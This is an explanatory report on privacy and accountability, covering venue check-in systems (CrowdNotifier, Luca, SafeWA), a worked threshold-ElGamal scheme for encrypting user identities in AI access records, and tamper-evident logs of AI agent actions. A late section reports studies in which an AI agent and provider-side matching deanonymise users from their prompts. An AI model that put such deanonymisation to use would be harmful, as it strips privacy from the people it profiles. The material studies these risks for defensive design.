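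To verify a key, the health authority recomputes $id$ for the café and the hour, encrypts a random test message to it, and checks that the uploaded key opens the message. This check also prevents false warnings from forged codes. An attacker might paste a code on a mosque's door that displays the mosque's name, and later upload its key as if it belonged to a gym with a real outbreak. Because $id$ depends on the venue's name, the key would fail the check and the worshippers' phones would show no warning.

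### Why an ordinary key pair would not be enough

Lueks and colleagues considered three simpler designs. In the UK and New Zealand apps, the phone stores a plain identifier, which the controlling partner in the earlier example could recognise.

The venue could instead print an ordinary public key in its QR code, and the phone could use it to encrypt each record. The partner would then see only scrambled data until the clinic had its first infected visitor. To warn people, the clinic would have to publish its private key, which decrypts every record any phone ever made there. The partner could then take the phone, try the published key and confirm a visit, even one from a different week than the infected visitor's.

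A venue could also change its QR code every day, as in the French protocol Cléa, so that an old code would reveal nothing about other days. But the venue would need screens, or staff who remembered to replace every printed code, and the protection would lapse on any day they forgot. With identity-based encryption, the café can leave the same printed code on its tables for months.

### Speed on ordinary phones

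The extra mathematics took little time to compute. Lueks and colleagues ran each operation 1,000 times on a laptop and five phones. Making a record took between 1.6 milliseconds on an iPhone 11 Pro and 7.0 milliseconds on a Pixel 2. Trying a key that did not fit took between 0.9 and 4.5 milliseconds. In a web browser on the laptop, the owner's step took 1.4 milliseconds per key and the health authority's check took 19.1 milliseconds.

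The paper assumes five records a day on each phone, and 150 affected venues a day that each publish three keys. The phone has to try each key on each record, which takes 5 × 150 × 3 = 2,250 attempts. This took less than 12 seconds on every phone tested. Each key is 80 bytes, so the phone would download about 36 kilobytes a day for the 450 keys. The figure of 150 venues a day is generous, since the UK marked only 226 venues between September 2020 and January 2021.

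### What CrowdNotifier does not protect against

The design does not address some attacks. The health authority can fail to start a trace, and a café owner can display a useless code or refuse to release a key. Lueks and colleagues thought incentives, rather than technology, would have to deal with these attacks. They also assumed the authority had its own procedures to stop it from alerting a venue that no patient had visited. The owner's cooperation provides a second check, although a government could compel it by law.

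The system protects users against someone who gets hold of their phone once, but not against an attacker who controls it continuously and can watch every check-in as it happens. It also fails if the same attacker controls both the health authority and the code at the door. If a patient lies about where they have been, an honest authority and an honest venue owner may warn people who were never at risk.

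Theft of the tracing code is also a danger, because the thief could use the master private key inside it to open any of the café's records found on a phone. Lueks and colleagues suggest splitting this key in two and encrypting one part so that only the health authority can read it. A thief would then need the authority's help, as with threshold decryption, where several key holders must act together.

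### Germany's Luca app

Many German states required event organisers to record visitors' personal data, which an anonymous phone-based system could not do. Researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, cited this requirement and the Luca app's earlier launch as reasons why states chose Luca. Luca stored everyone's check-ins on a central server, as SafeEntry did, but encrypted the names so that a health department could read them only with the venue's help.

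The company described the design in a security concept published in January 2021 (luca, 2021). At registration, the app encrypted the user's contact details, uploaded them to Luca's server and kept the key on the phone. The server gave the user a pseudonym, a code that stood for them. At a restaurant, the app encrypted the pseudonym and the key to the contact details so that only health departments could decrypt them, and displayed the result as a QR code that changed every minute. The restaurant's scanner added a second layer of encryption with the restaurant's key and sent the result to the server.

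If a visitor fell ill, their app could release a secret that let Luca's server find all their check-ins from roughly the past two weeks. The server then emailed the venues. Each venue removed its layer of encryption from the records of people who had been there at the time, and the health department removed the inner layer to get their names and phone numbers.

All health departments shared one key for the inner layer, and the first employee to log in each day replaced it. The departments had to share the key because a museum visitor in Berlin might fall ill at home in Munich, and the Munich department would then need to contact the museum's other visitors.

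luca told users that neither the venue nor the company could decrypt their contact and location data. Stadler, Lueks and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary Analysis of Potential Harms in the Luca Tracing System*, showed that the company could learn a great deal without decrypting anything. Luca's server knew which scanner had sent each check-in and at what time, so it could count the people in any venue as they came and went. It also received the network address and type of each visitor's phone. If the same model of phone with the same address checked in at a mosque at 13:00 and at a law firm at 15:00, the server could probably link the two visits. A small test found that a phone kept its address for as long as it stayed connected. Friends who arrived within seconds of each other and left together were easy to group.

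When a patient shared their history, this also revealed to the server every venue they had visited under their pseudonym and the pseudonyms of the people the department wanted to contact. The server could try to match a pseudonym to a person through the network address or the phone number given at registration.

A dishonest operator could also have broken both layers of encryption. Requests to decrypt reached the venue through Luca's server, and the venue could not check that a health department had made them. The operator could request five hours of records when the department wanted only one. Luca also supplied the web pages on which venues and health departments used their private keys. The company, or a hacker who had broken into its server, could alter a page for one department during one session and copy the private key that gave access to all the daily keys.

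Stadler and colleagues thought certificates could fix some of these problems. A certificate is a statement from a trusted outside body that a key belongs to a particular health department, and without one the server could substitute a key of its own. Certificates were already part of the January concept, but the version that Stadler and colleagues analysed in March did not have them. The researchers considered two other weaknesses inherent in the design. More than 400 health departments shared access to the daily key, and the party that was not supposed to read the data wrote the software that decrypted it. Publishing the source code would not help with the second problem, because the server could still send altered code to a chosen user.

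luca (2021) replied that its critics had developed a rival system, and two of the four, Lueks and Troncoso, had indeed designed CrowdNotifier. The company said that it would get certificates from a subsidiary of the federal printing office once states signed contracts, and that pseudonyms would in future change with each check-in. Installing separate software at venues would have dealt with the altered web pages, but the company had rejected this as impractical. It also said that almost any app or website could misuse network addresses, that luca did not, and that the law forbade it. But most apps do not hold a timeline of the places their users have visited. The company's answer also meant that, even with encryption, this part of users' privacy depended on its good behaviour.

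Leading security researchers opposed Luca in HGI's *Joint Statement on Digital Contact Tracing* and made the same objection. They said double encryption did not provide the promised security because the surrounding data was enough to build profiles of people's movements.

Other flaws came from how the company built the system. Luca issued key fobs with a printed QR code to people without smartphones. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, publicised the finding that anyone who scanned a fob could see where its owner had checked in. The January concept had warned that fixed codes could not protect people as well as the app did, so people without smartphones had the weakest protection. The club also reported that the text-message check of phone numbers did not work, which made it easy to create fake accounts in bulk and check them in anywhere.

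In the Android version of Luca, an attacker could pass off a public venue's code as the code for a private meeting and so obtain sensitive information, according to MITRE's *CVE-2021-33839* (2021). AlgorithmWatch's *Vulnerability in contact tracing app Luca* described another flaw, through which an attacker could have targeted health departments by hiding malicious code in the data they received as spreadsheets. Germany's federal security office considered this attack plausible but found no sign that anyone had used it, and the company behind Luca fixed the flaw.

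### Western Australia's SafeWA audit

Western Australia's SafeWA was a central register without Luca's double encryption. By the end of May 2021 it had more than 1.9 million registered users and over 217 million check-ins. The state's Auditor General examined its security that year and also found that police had accessed its data, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*.

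The health department, WA Health, stored the check-in records and their encryption keys on Amazon's cloud service and let Amazon manage the keys. WA Health said that Amazon needed access to the keys for maintenance and technical support. WA Health could have managed the keys itself and prevented Amazon from seeing them. The auditor considered it unlikely, but possible, that a foreign authority would order Amazon to disclose the records. WA Health could ask Amazon to keep the data in Australia but could not force it to.

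WA Health also did not monitor the logs of who had opened SafeWA data, so an employee could have looked up a former partner's movements without anyone noticing. An AI access register would need the same kind of log, checked by someone outside the team that uses the register.

Before launch, WA Health found that people could register with a wrong phone number or somebody else's. It partly fixed the problem before the app went live and fully fixed it in February 2021. Until then, anyone could have created fake accounts and check-ins. A badly managed change also caused an outage soon after launch.

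Two other contact-tracing systems, Mothership and PHOCUS, also used SafeWA data, so a weakness in either could expose check-in records even if SafeWA itself was secure. Mothership had a weak password policy and used multi-factor authentication inconsistently. The Western Australian Auditor General's later report on PHOCUS, *COVID-19 Contact Tracing System* (2022), noted that WA Health had addressed many of its findings during the audit and accepted all its recommendations.

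### Where an AI access record could be kept

The same choices arise for AI services, plus another because both the deployer and the provider handle the user's requests. What follows is inferred from the venue systems.

If a deployer such as a hospital keeps the records, much as a café kept its paper list, an investigator has to ask the hospital for the nurse's name. A thief who breaks into one hospital's records learns nothing about the staff of another. But the investigator has to rely on the hospital to have kept a usable log and to be honest about it. Café owners had little reason to forge a visitor list, but a company that runs scams through its AI account has a strong reason to invent or delete entries.

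If the AI provider keeps the access records, one company holds the records of all its customers, as Luca's operator did. It can answer an investigator quickly, but only about users who have an account directly with it. The provider could encrypt the user codes so that it needed another organisation's help to read them. Luca's case suggests that this would protect the records much better from a thief than from the provider. The provider would still see network addresses and times, and it would also receive the text of every request, which had no equivalent on Luca's server. If the provider also wrote the encryption software, it could change it.

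A state register would work like SafeEntry. The hospital, the platform and the provider would send their entries to one government server, and an investigator could follow session S-7731 from the provider to the nurse with a single search. An official could just as easily list everyone who had used a counselling chatbot, or check which AI services a journalist used, without the companies running those services knowing. A break-in would expose the users of every service at once.

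The user's own device could also keep the records, as in CrowdNotifier. Suppose the provider discovers that version 5.1 of its model gave wrong drug doses between 14:00 and 15:00 on 3 March. It could publish the version and the hour, and each device could check its records and, if it found a match, warn its owner to recheck any advice from that session. The provider would not need to know who had asked about medicines. This would suit faulty advice or a leak of users' data, where the people in the records are the ones who need help.

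A system like CrowdNotifier would not help an investigator find the person who attacked the power company's network. The investigator could publish the hour of the attack, and the attacker's device might find a match, but only the attacker would see it, because CrowdNotifier protects privacy by having phones send nothing back. Changing the software to report matches would not solve the problem, because the attacker could delete the record or use a modified app that never reported. The investigator would then receive the names of honest users who had been active in that hour, but not the attacker's.

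## Encrypting the user's identity in an AI access record

An investigator may later need to know who used a session, but the company that keeps the access records does not. The company can encrypt each user's identity and leave the decryption keys with outside organisations. The check-in app Luca used a similar arrangement, but its operator also wrote the decryption software and could have bypassed the encryption.

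Encryption of this kind suits a service that sells to strangers, such as an online protein-design service used by freelance biologists, but makes little sense for a hospital, which already knows who its nurses are. No published system appears to encrypt identities this way in AI access records. *VeilFL* (2026) comes close, but it is designed for federated learning, in which many participants train a model together without pooling their data.

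### From a passport check to an encrypted record

The biologist first needs an anonymous credential, a digital statement that lets its holder prove a fact without showing who they are. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes an issuer that vouches for the user, the user, and a verifier that checks the proof. The issuer could be the biologist's bank, which has already checked a passport. The bank picks a random identity code, writes it next to the biologist's name in its own directory, and signs a credential containing the code. The credential stays on the biologist's phone.

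An ordinary digital signature would not keep the biologist anonymous, because the phone would have to show the same string of digits to every service and the bank would recognise it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes signature schemes that avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves a statement is true without revealing anything else. The biologist can prove, without showing the signature or any personal data, that an approved institution has checked their identity.

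A government could issue such credentials too. Eagen, Ngo and colleagues (2026) built an anonymous credential system, OpenAC, to fit the framework for the European Union's digital identity wallet. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. One remedy is to split the signing key among several issuers so that a set number of them must cooperate to issue each credential.

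To start a session, the phone computes a pseudonym

$$P = F(k, \text{service} \parallel \text{month})$$

where $k$ is a secret number in the credential and $F$ is a function whose output looks random to anyone without $k$. The biologist has the same pseudonym at the protein-design service all month, so the service can block someone who breaks its rules. Another service sees a different pseudonym and cannot match the two. OONI, a project in which volunteers measure internet censorship, needed something similar for its own credential system, with pseudonyms that depend on the volunteer's network.

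The phone then encrypts the identity code under the key holders' public key and attaches a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank's signature is valid, that the encrypted code is the one the bank signed, and that the pseudonym comes from the same credential. It also includes the session number, so nobody can reuse it for another session. Without the proof, a user could encrypt a random number to stay untraceable, or copy someone else's encrypted code to frame them.

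The service checks the proof and stores it with the pseudonym, the encrypted identity code, the model version and the session's start and end times. If investigators later need a name, they take that one record to the key holders, which might be a court office, a data protection regulator, a university, a consumer association and an audit firm. Any three of the five can decrypt the code, and the bank can then look it up in its directory. The service does not learn the name unless the investigators pass it on.

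### ElGamal encryption with a shared key

The design can use ElGamal encryption, which Taher ElGamal published in 1985. Real systems use enormous numbers, but this example uses remainders after division by 23. The base is $g = 2$, and its powers repeat every 11 steps because $2^{11} = 2048$ leaves a remainder of 1. The example therefore reduces exponents modulo 11 and all other numbers modulo 23.

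The secret key is a number $s$, and the public key is $h = g^s$. If $s = 7$, then $h = 2^7 = 128$, which leaves 13. To encrypt an identity code $M$, the phone picks a random number $r$ and computes

$$c_1 = g^r, \qquad c_2 = M \cdot h^r.$$

Suppose the biologist's code is 6 and the phone picks $r = 3$. Then $c_1 = 2^3 = 8$. Dividing $13^3$ by 23 leaves a remainder of 12, and dividing $6 \times 12 = 72$ by 23 leaves 3, so $c_2 = 3$. The service stores the pair (8, 3). If the phone picks $r = 6$ for the next session, the service stores (18, 13), and nothing in the two pairs shows that they contain the same code.

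Anyone who knows $s$ can compute $c_1^s$, which equals $h^r$, and divide it out of $c_2$ to recover $M$. One organisation with that power could identify every user of the service. The key holders avoid this with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. They hide the key in a quadratic curve whose value at zero is $s$, with the other coefficients chosen at random. Here both happen to be 1:

$$f(x) = 7 + x + x^2 \pmod{11}.$$

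Each holder gets one point on the curve. When an investigator brings the record (8, 3), holder $i$ computes a partial decryption $d_i = c_1^{f(i)}$ and keeps the share $f(i)$ secret.

| Key holder | Share $f(i)$ | Partial decryption $d_i = 8^{f(i)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Court office | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Regulator | 2 | 18 |
| 3. University | 8 | 4 |
| 4. Consumer association | 5 | 16 |
| 5. Audit firm | 4 | 2 |

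Exactly one quadratic passes through any three of these points, so three shares determine the value at zero. Each share counts with a weight that depends only on which holders take part:

$$\lambda_j = \prod_{m \neq j} \frac{m}{m - j}.$$

For holders 1, 3 and 4, the weights are 2, −2 and 1. They give $2 \times 9 - 2 \times 8 + 5 = 7$, the secret key. But the holders never do this sum, because the same weights work as exponents on the partial decryptions:

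$$\frac{d_1^{2} \cdot d_4}{d_3^{2}} = \frac{81 \times 16}{16} = 81 \equiv 12 \pmod{23}.$$

The number 12 is $h^r$, which masked the identity code $M$. The investigator solves $12M = 3$ modulo 23 and gets $M = 6$, since $12 \times 6 = 72$, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. This value of $h^r$ unmasks only this record. Nobody has seen the key, so nobody can use it to open the records of the biologist's other sessions or of other customers.

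If one person draws the curve, that person knows the whole key. To avoid this, each of the five holders can draw their own curve and send every other holder one point on it. Each holder adds the points they receive to a point on their own curve, which gives them one point on the sum of all five curves without anyone seeing the whole sum.

### What dishonest key holders can do

Suppose the court office and the university secretly pool their shares, 9 and 8. They can work out that the key equals 2 plus the consumer association's share, modulo 11. That share could be any number from 0 to 10, and each gives a different key. All eleven keys are still equally likely, so the two organizations have learned nothing about the key.

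They also know the public key. In the toy example, they could try all eleven exponents until $2^s$ gave 13. At real sizes, nobody knows how to find the exponent with an ordinary computer, but a large enough quantum computer could, and it would then decrypt every record that someone had kept. *VeilFL* includes a proof that a group below the threshold cannot recover a user's code, given standard assumptions about the encryption. The proof does not cover collusion by three of the five holders, who could together recover users' codes.

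Two dishonest holders can still do some harm. They see which records investigators want to open and could warn the suspect. They can refuse to help, although the other three can decrypt the record without them. They could also send a false partial decryption, causing the trace to fail or lead to the wrong person.

*VeilFL* uses Chaum-Pedersen proofs to detect false partial decryptions. Each holder publishes a check value $g^{f(i)}$ in advance. The court office's share is 9, so its check value is $2^9$, which is 6 modulo 23. It must later prove that its partial decryption, which also happens to be 9, uses the same secret exponent. It picks a random number, say 2, and publishes $2^2 = 4$ and $8^2 = 64$, which is 18 modulo 23. A hash function supplies an unpredictable challenge, say 5. The court office responds with $2 + 5 \times 9 = 47$, which is 3 modulo 11. Anyone can check that $2^3$ matches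 $4 \times 6^5$ (both are 8 modulo 23) and that $8^3$ matches $18 \times 9^5$ (both are 6). At real sizes, a holder who had used another exponent would have practically no chance of passing, and the random number keeps the share hidden.

A dishonest service could try to disguise one record as another. Multiplying the two numbers in (8, 3) by 8 and 12 respectively, modulo 23, gives (18, 13), which contains the same identity code but looks unrelated. The service could attach this new pair to a session that investigators have permission to open, and so learn the name of a customer nobody was investigating. The key holders must therefore check the phone's original proof, which includes the session number, before they answer.

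VeilFL also splits the opening into two stages, with a separate group of key holders for each. The first group recovers a code that links faults by the same participant but does not name anyone. Honest members of the second group help identify the participant only after a set number of linked faults. An AI service could use the first stage to check whether three suspicious sessions under different pseudonyms came from one person. But requiring a set number of faults before identification would be a poor rule for an AI service, because a single session might cause severe harm.

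### Logging every opening

The key holders' actions also need to be recorded. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of that entry. If the regulator deletes the entry showing that it decrypted a user's identity on 5 March, the hash in the next entry will no longer match the entry before it.

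Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, apply this method to the actions of AI agents. They also group entries into batches and hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until one fingerprint stands for the whole batch. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets an auditor confirm that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 with only seven other fingerprints. Each batch is also chained to the one before:

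$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

where $M_t$ is the fingerprint of batch $t$ and $H$ is the hash function. The system publishes $R_t$ on a public blockchain, so the operator cannot later swap in a different history. In tests it caught every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms.

The recorder cannot show that every event reached it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that it can. Key holders could reduce this problem by refusing to decrypt until they receive confirmation that the request has been logged. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system that also logs first, built for AI services that process prompts inside protected hardware. Before releasing any user data, CORDE logs the exact contents, the recipient and the stated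 reason, then waits for confirmation that the entry was recorded. Users can read the entries about their own data.

An operator could cheat by recording openings in one log while showing users another, or by showing users an old copy from before an opening. CORDE's log has its own key pair, created inside the protected hardware. Users check that the log they read has the same public key as the log the service writes to, and the hardware keeps track of the latest version. With a log like this, the biologist could search for their own session numbers and see whether anyone had opened them.

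Three corrupt key holders could still decrypt a record on a private computer without logging it. Tamper-resistant devices would make this harder. *bpK#* (2026), a design for pseudonyms in national identity systems, envisages keeping certain secret keys in hardware security modules that log each computation so that data protection authorities can audit it. If each key holder kept its share in such a device, a corrupt group would also have to defeat the protections of three devices.

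Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event under its own key, which the operator can give to an auditor. But it derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, so a court that orders the operator to hand over that key can read the whole batch. If key holders provide partial decryptions instead, they can comply with an order about one session without revealing anything that decrypts another.

### What other methods give up

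The drawback of encrypting every user's identity in advance is that each record contains a name someone could recover, even though investigators will never need most of these names. The main alternatives involve different trade-offs.

| Method | Who can name a user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted identity with shared key | A quorum of key holders | Every record can be opened |
| Group signature | The group's manager | One organisation can identify everyone |
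| Privacy Pass token | Nobody, if the parties do not collude | No way to trace a harm |
| Personhood credential | Nobody, by design | The service can block a person but not identify them |
| Trusted hardware | Depends on the program inside | Users must trust the chip and its maker |
| Records split between two agencies | An authority that can compel both | The protection is legal, not mathematical |

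With a group signature, the biologist would sign each session as a member of the group of verified customers. Anyone could check that some member had signed, but only the group's manager could find out which one. *Lacan* (2026), a design for accountability in anonymous networks, uses traceable signatures, a variant with one procedure for identifying who made a signature and another for finding a chosen member's signatures. The second procedure would help investigators who already have a suspect. If the records held encrypted identities instead, investigators would have to open other people's records to find all of the suspect's sessions, except those under a pseudonym they had already identified as the suspect's.

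Traceable signatures also let a member prove that a signature is their own, according to *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025). A biologist under suspicion could use this to show which sessions were theirs.

Privacy Pass tokens work more like prepaid tickets. In the version that uses blind signatures, the user's device disguises a random number, the issuer signs it, and the device removes the disguise. The device then has a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen, and it can use this signed number as a token once. OONI's *Probe Security Without Identification* notes that Apple and Google have used blind signatures in their privacy relay and VPN services. Anonymous credentials suit repeated use better, because a user can present the same one many times.

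With tokens of this kind, an investigator cannot recover the user's name. *ZK API Usage Credits* proposes a system for anonymous access to language models in which users pay a deposit in advance and attach a one-time tag to each request, which stops them from spending the same credit twice. The server can enforce its rules through the deposits without knowing users' names. This works for spam and unpaid bills, but losing a deposit would hardly deter an attacker planning to shut down a power company.

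Some schemes reveal the identity of a user who exceeds a usage limit. In *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025), using the same tag twice produces two equations that anyone with the log can solve for the user's public identifier, without a key holder's agreement. A user who stays within the limit remains anonymous even after doing serious harm. The scheme uses lattice mathematics, which researchers expect to withstand quantum computers, unlike ElGamal encryption.

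Tokens can also be less anonymous than they look. *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* proves that the three main variants of Privacy Pass can carry hidden information. An app could use this to track its user, and even an auditor with every private key in the protocol would not notice. The paper suggests that authorities could use the same method for lawful tracing. That tracing would be hidden from users, which is worse than an openly declared mechanism with a log.

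Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials in 2024 to help services distinguish people from AI. A trusted issuer gives each person one credential, which shows that the holder is a real person without identifying them. Each holder has a stable pseudonym at each service, so someone who has been banned cannot simply open more accounts. An AI service could combine these credentials with an access record, but investigators would find only a pseudonym and have no way to link it to a name.

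Trusted hardware can replace much of the cryptography. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that keeps its data secret even from the machine's owner, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka et al., 2026) uses one to limit how often anonymous users can call a service, and its examples include AI services for sensitive topics. The user sends an encrypted credential and a counter. The sealed program checks them and gives the service a one-time code that does not reveal the user, and the service refuses any code it has seen before. STAR was not designed to identify anyone. It also leaves hardware-level attacks out of scope, so a flaw in the chip could expose users even if the program had no bugs.

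China's planned identity system for AI agents divides the identifying information between two bodies, instead of dividing a decryption key. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, the State Information Center knows which reference number belongs to an agent, and the Ministry of Public Security knows which person belongs to that number. To get a name, an authority must compel both bodies to disclose what they know. The paper, written by people who work for organisations connected with the system, concedes that threshold decryption resists abuse better, because an improper trace is computationally impossible without a quorum of key holders. It adds that several institutions would have to manage, replace and recover the keys, and that a legitimate trace would fail if too few key holders were available.

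The two-agency design also leaves a gap in oversight, because no single body can check a whole trace. Each agency can log its own step, but a body that combined the logs would hold both halves of the secret. The system does not notify the person identified. A shared key suits an audit better, because an auditor can confirm, without learning the name, that three holders answered a request.

### Measured costs

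Published measurements cover parts of the design but not the whole. STAR handles about 13,900 requests a second on each processor core and adds 192 bytes of communication per request. At 600 requests a second, the reselling platform in the hospital example would need less than 5% of one core. Shiina and colleagues found that CORDE's logging added 0.44% to the time an AI agent took on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents frequently call outside services.

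Agent Flight Recorder added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 events, in batches of 100, cost $2.30. If the protein-design service logged one event for each of 20,000 daily sessions, it would store about 10 megabytes and pay 46 cents a day.

The zero-knowledge proofs need more computing. Akama and colleagues classify schemes based on them as a heavy load for servers, and found STAR about 28 times faster than two earlier anonymous systems, ARC and Scrappy. STAR responds in a few hundred microseconds, so the other two probably take several milliseconds. An access record needs only one proof per session, and 20,000 sessions a day is about one every four seconds. Even if each proof took a tenth of a second to check, one processor core would be idle most of the time. The five organisations would probably cost more than the computing, because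 they need secure devices, trained staff and someone to answer urgent requests at night.

### Identifying users without decrypting their names

The protein-design service still receives the biologist's prompts, and what people write often reveals who they are. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested how well a provider could identify users who switched to an anonymising service in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* They took real conversations whose users they could tell apart, treated the most recent quarter as anonymous, and matched it to older conversations by meaning and style.

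The attack correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of the roughly 30 known users in a set of programmers' chats with coding agents. In a set of general chatbot conversations with roughly 500 to 1,500 known users, the best result was about 10%. In both cases, the attack wrongly matched no more than 10% of people who were not in the provider's records. Software that removed identifying details and rewrote the prompts made almost no difference.

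An attacker may not need earlier conversations with the same company. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and pseudonymous material from users of the Hacker News forum and from people Anthropic had interviewed about AI. The agent identified people with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

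These attacks use text, which an access record doesn't contain. They are a strong reason to keep content logs separate from access records, because a pseudonym shared by both would link every prompt to the encrypted name. Companies can also limit how much of the prompts they see. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system that looks for misuse across related conversations and sends the company only a narrow safety signal.

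Numbers alone can also identify people. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the technical traces that companies share when an AI agent makes a mistake. They tested 15 ways of removing or disguising personal data, using synthetic customers. An attacker who knew how many database rows each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of 240 runs, whichever method the company used. The attack stopped working when Xu and colleagues also removed certain counters, and their main diagnostic program could still repair the faults.

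A former Hugging Face engineer raised a similar problem with anonymous access to language models in a comment on *ZK API Usage Credits*. The engineer argued that a simple algorithm could group requests from the same user by how many tokens each answer contains and how long it takes, both of which are visible to the server. The comment included no measurements, but together with Xu's results it supports leaving token counts out of access records. Billing systems need those counts, so the company would have to keep its billing data separate.

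Session times are harder to leave out. Suppose 20,000 people use the protein-design service in a month and about 200 of them are active in any ten-minute period. A service employee who knows one time when the biologist was online can narrow the search to about 200 pseudonyms. A second known time would leave the biologist and about two others, if people's habits are unrelated, and a third would usually leave only the biologist. The employee could then see all of the biologist's sessions that month without decrypting anything. Giving each user a new pseudonym every day would expose only one day of sessions at a time, but it would also make misuse spread over a week harder for the service to notice.

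### The objection that keys will be stolen or misused

Many security researchers think that nobody should build a power to open records. The best-known statement of this view is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson and colleagues, which opposed government demands for access to encrypted communications. The designers of the Chinese system answer three arguments from this debate for their own case: whoever holds the keys becomes a target for thieves, the extra machinery complicates a system and so creates new weaknesses, and once governments have such a power, it becomes normal and hard to take back.

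The designers consider the first argument answered, since a thief who breaks into one of their two agencies gets only half of what they need. A shared key offers similar protection, because a thief would have to break into three of the five key holders, get the encrypted records from the service, and then find the matching names at the bank.

But the bank's files are worth stealing on their own. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, argues that even with zero-knowledge proofs, someone must first check identity documents, and attackers can target that step. In 2026 a dark-web service listed 153 million scans of US and Canadian driver's licences, reportedly traced to IDScan.net. Hackers also obtained about 70,000 identity documents from a firm working for the chat service Discord. Banks and other issuers that already know their customers would at least avoid creating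 another collection of passports, and they could keep the identity code without storing a new scan.

The complexity argument is stronger against a shared key than against the Chinese system, which its designers say relies on separate institutions instead of new cryptography. A mistake in the phone's proof could let users register false codes, which might go unnoticed until an investigation failed. The key holders' software could also contain a mistake that exposes their shares of the key.

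One reply is that *Keys Under Doormats* defended messages that the companies carrying them could not read, whereas most AI companies can already read their customers' account details and prompts. A court can also order the companies to hand these over. For those customers, encrypting the name takes power away from the company, and key holders can unlock only an identity, not a conversation. For people who now reach AI models through anonymising services, the same design would create a new power to trace them.

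The Chinese system's designers admit that their architecture does not answer the argument about precedent, and a shared key does not answer it either. The same calculation lets three holders trace an attack on a power station or the source of a newspaper story. If all five holders are in one country, a new law could compel any three of them to help. Placing them in several countries would make that harder, but a lawful trace would then need cross-border cooperation during the incident.

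## Use of the records for other purposes, and laws against it

Singapore and Western Australia both told the public that only contact tracers would use the data they collected, but police in both places then sought it for murder investigations. This is function creep, the use of data or a system beyond its original purpose. Both police forces acted lawfully, because each already had a general power to demand evidence and no statute exempted the new records from it.

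### Singapore's promise about TraceTogether

From at least mid-2020, Singapore's ministers said the government would use TraceTogether data only to trace COVID-19 contacts. Sign-ups were slow, and in November the government's pandemic task force linked further reopening to at least 70% of the population joining. In the speech *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, opposition leader Singh (2021) recalled that participation then rose from about 50% to 70% in roughly two weeks, reaching the target on 21 December.

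Two weeks after that, on 4 January 2021, a member of Parliament asked whether police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, replied that the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Under section 20 of the Code, an officer who considers data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation can order whoever has access to it to produce a copy (Asia Law Network, *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*). The government changed TraceTogether's privacy statement the same day. The police power also covered SafeEntry check-ins, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*.

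The next day, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, explained the mistake to Parliament: "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021). He pointed out that police could already obtain phone and banking records in the same way, even though those had their own privacy laws. On 8 January, the government acknowledged its error in writing and promised legislation (MDDI, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021).

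Police had by then asked for TraceTogether data once, for a murder in May 2020. They learned nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app, according to the home affairs ministry's closing speech on the new law (Tan, 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). Police will nevertheless keep the data from that case indefinitely, because someone may challenge the conviction years later. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) gives this as the only exception to the final deletion.

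### Section 82, clause by clause

Singapore's Parliament passed the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* on 2 February 2021, the day after the government introduced it. The bill covered SafeEntry, TraceTogether and a compatible device called BluePass, and applied to data that the systems had already collected. Most of the protection is in section 82.

Subsection (1) sets a single purpose. Government agencies may use data that identifies a person only for contact tracing, which includes maintaining the systems.

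Subsection (2) limits the police. No officer may demand, search or seize the data for an investigation or prosecution unless it concerns a serious offence. The bill lists seven categories:

- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism offences
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
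- escape from custody, if the escaper is likely to harm others imminently
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault

Ministers cannot add to this list by regulation and would have to go back to Parliament. Subsection (3) makes no such exception for other officials, so a tax inspector cannot ask for check-in records even in a serious case.

Subsection (4) lets people refuse an order that breaks these rules. Without it, someone who received an order about a shoplifting case would have to choose between handing over the data and risking prosecution. Subsection (5) makes it a crime for officials or contractors to misuse data they can access through their work, punishable by a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

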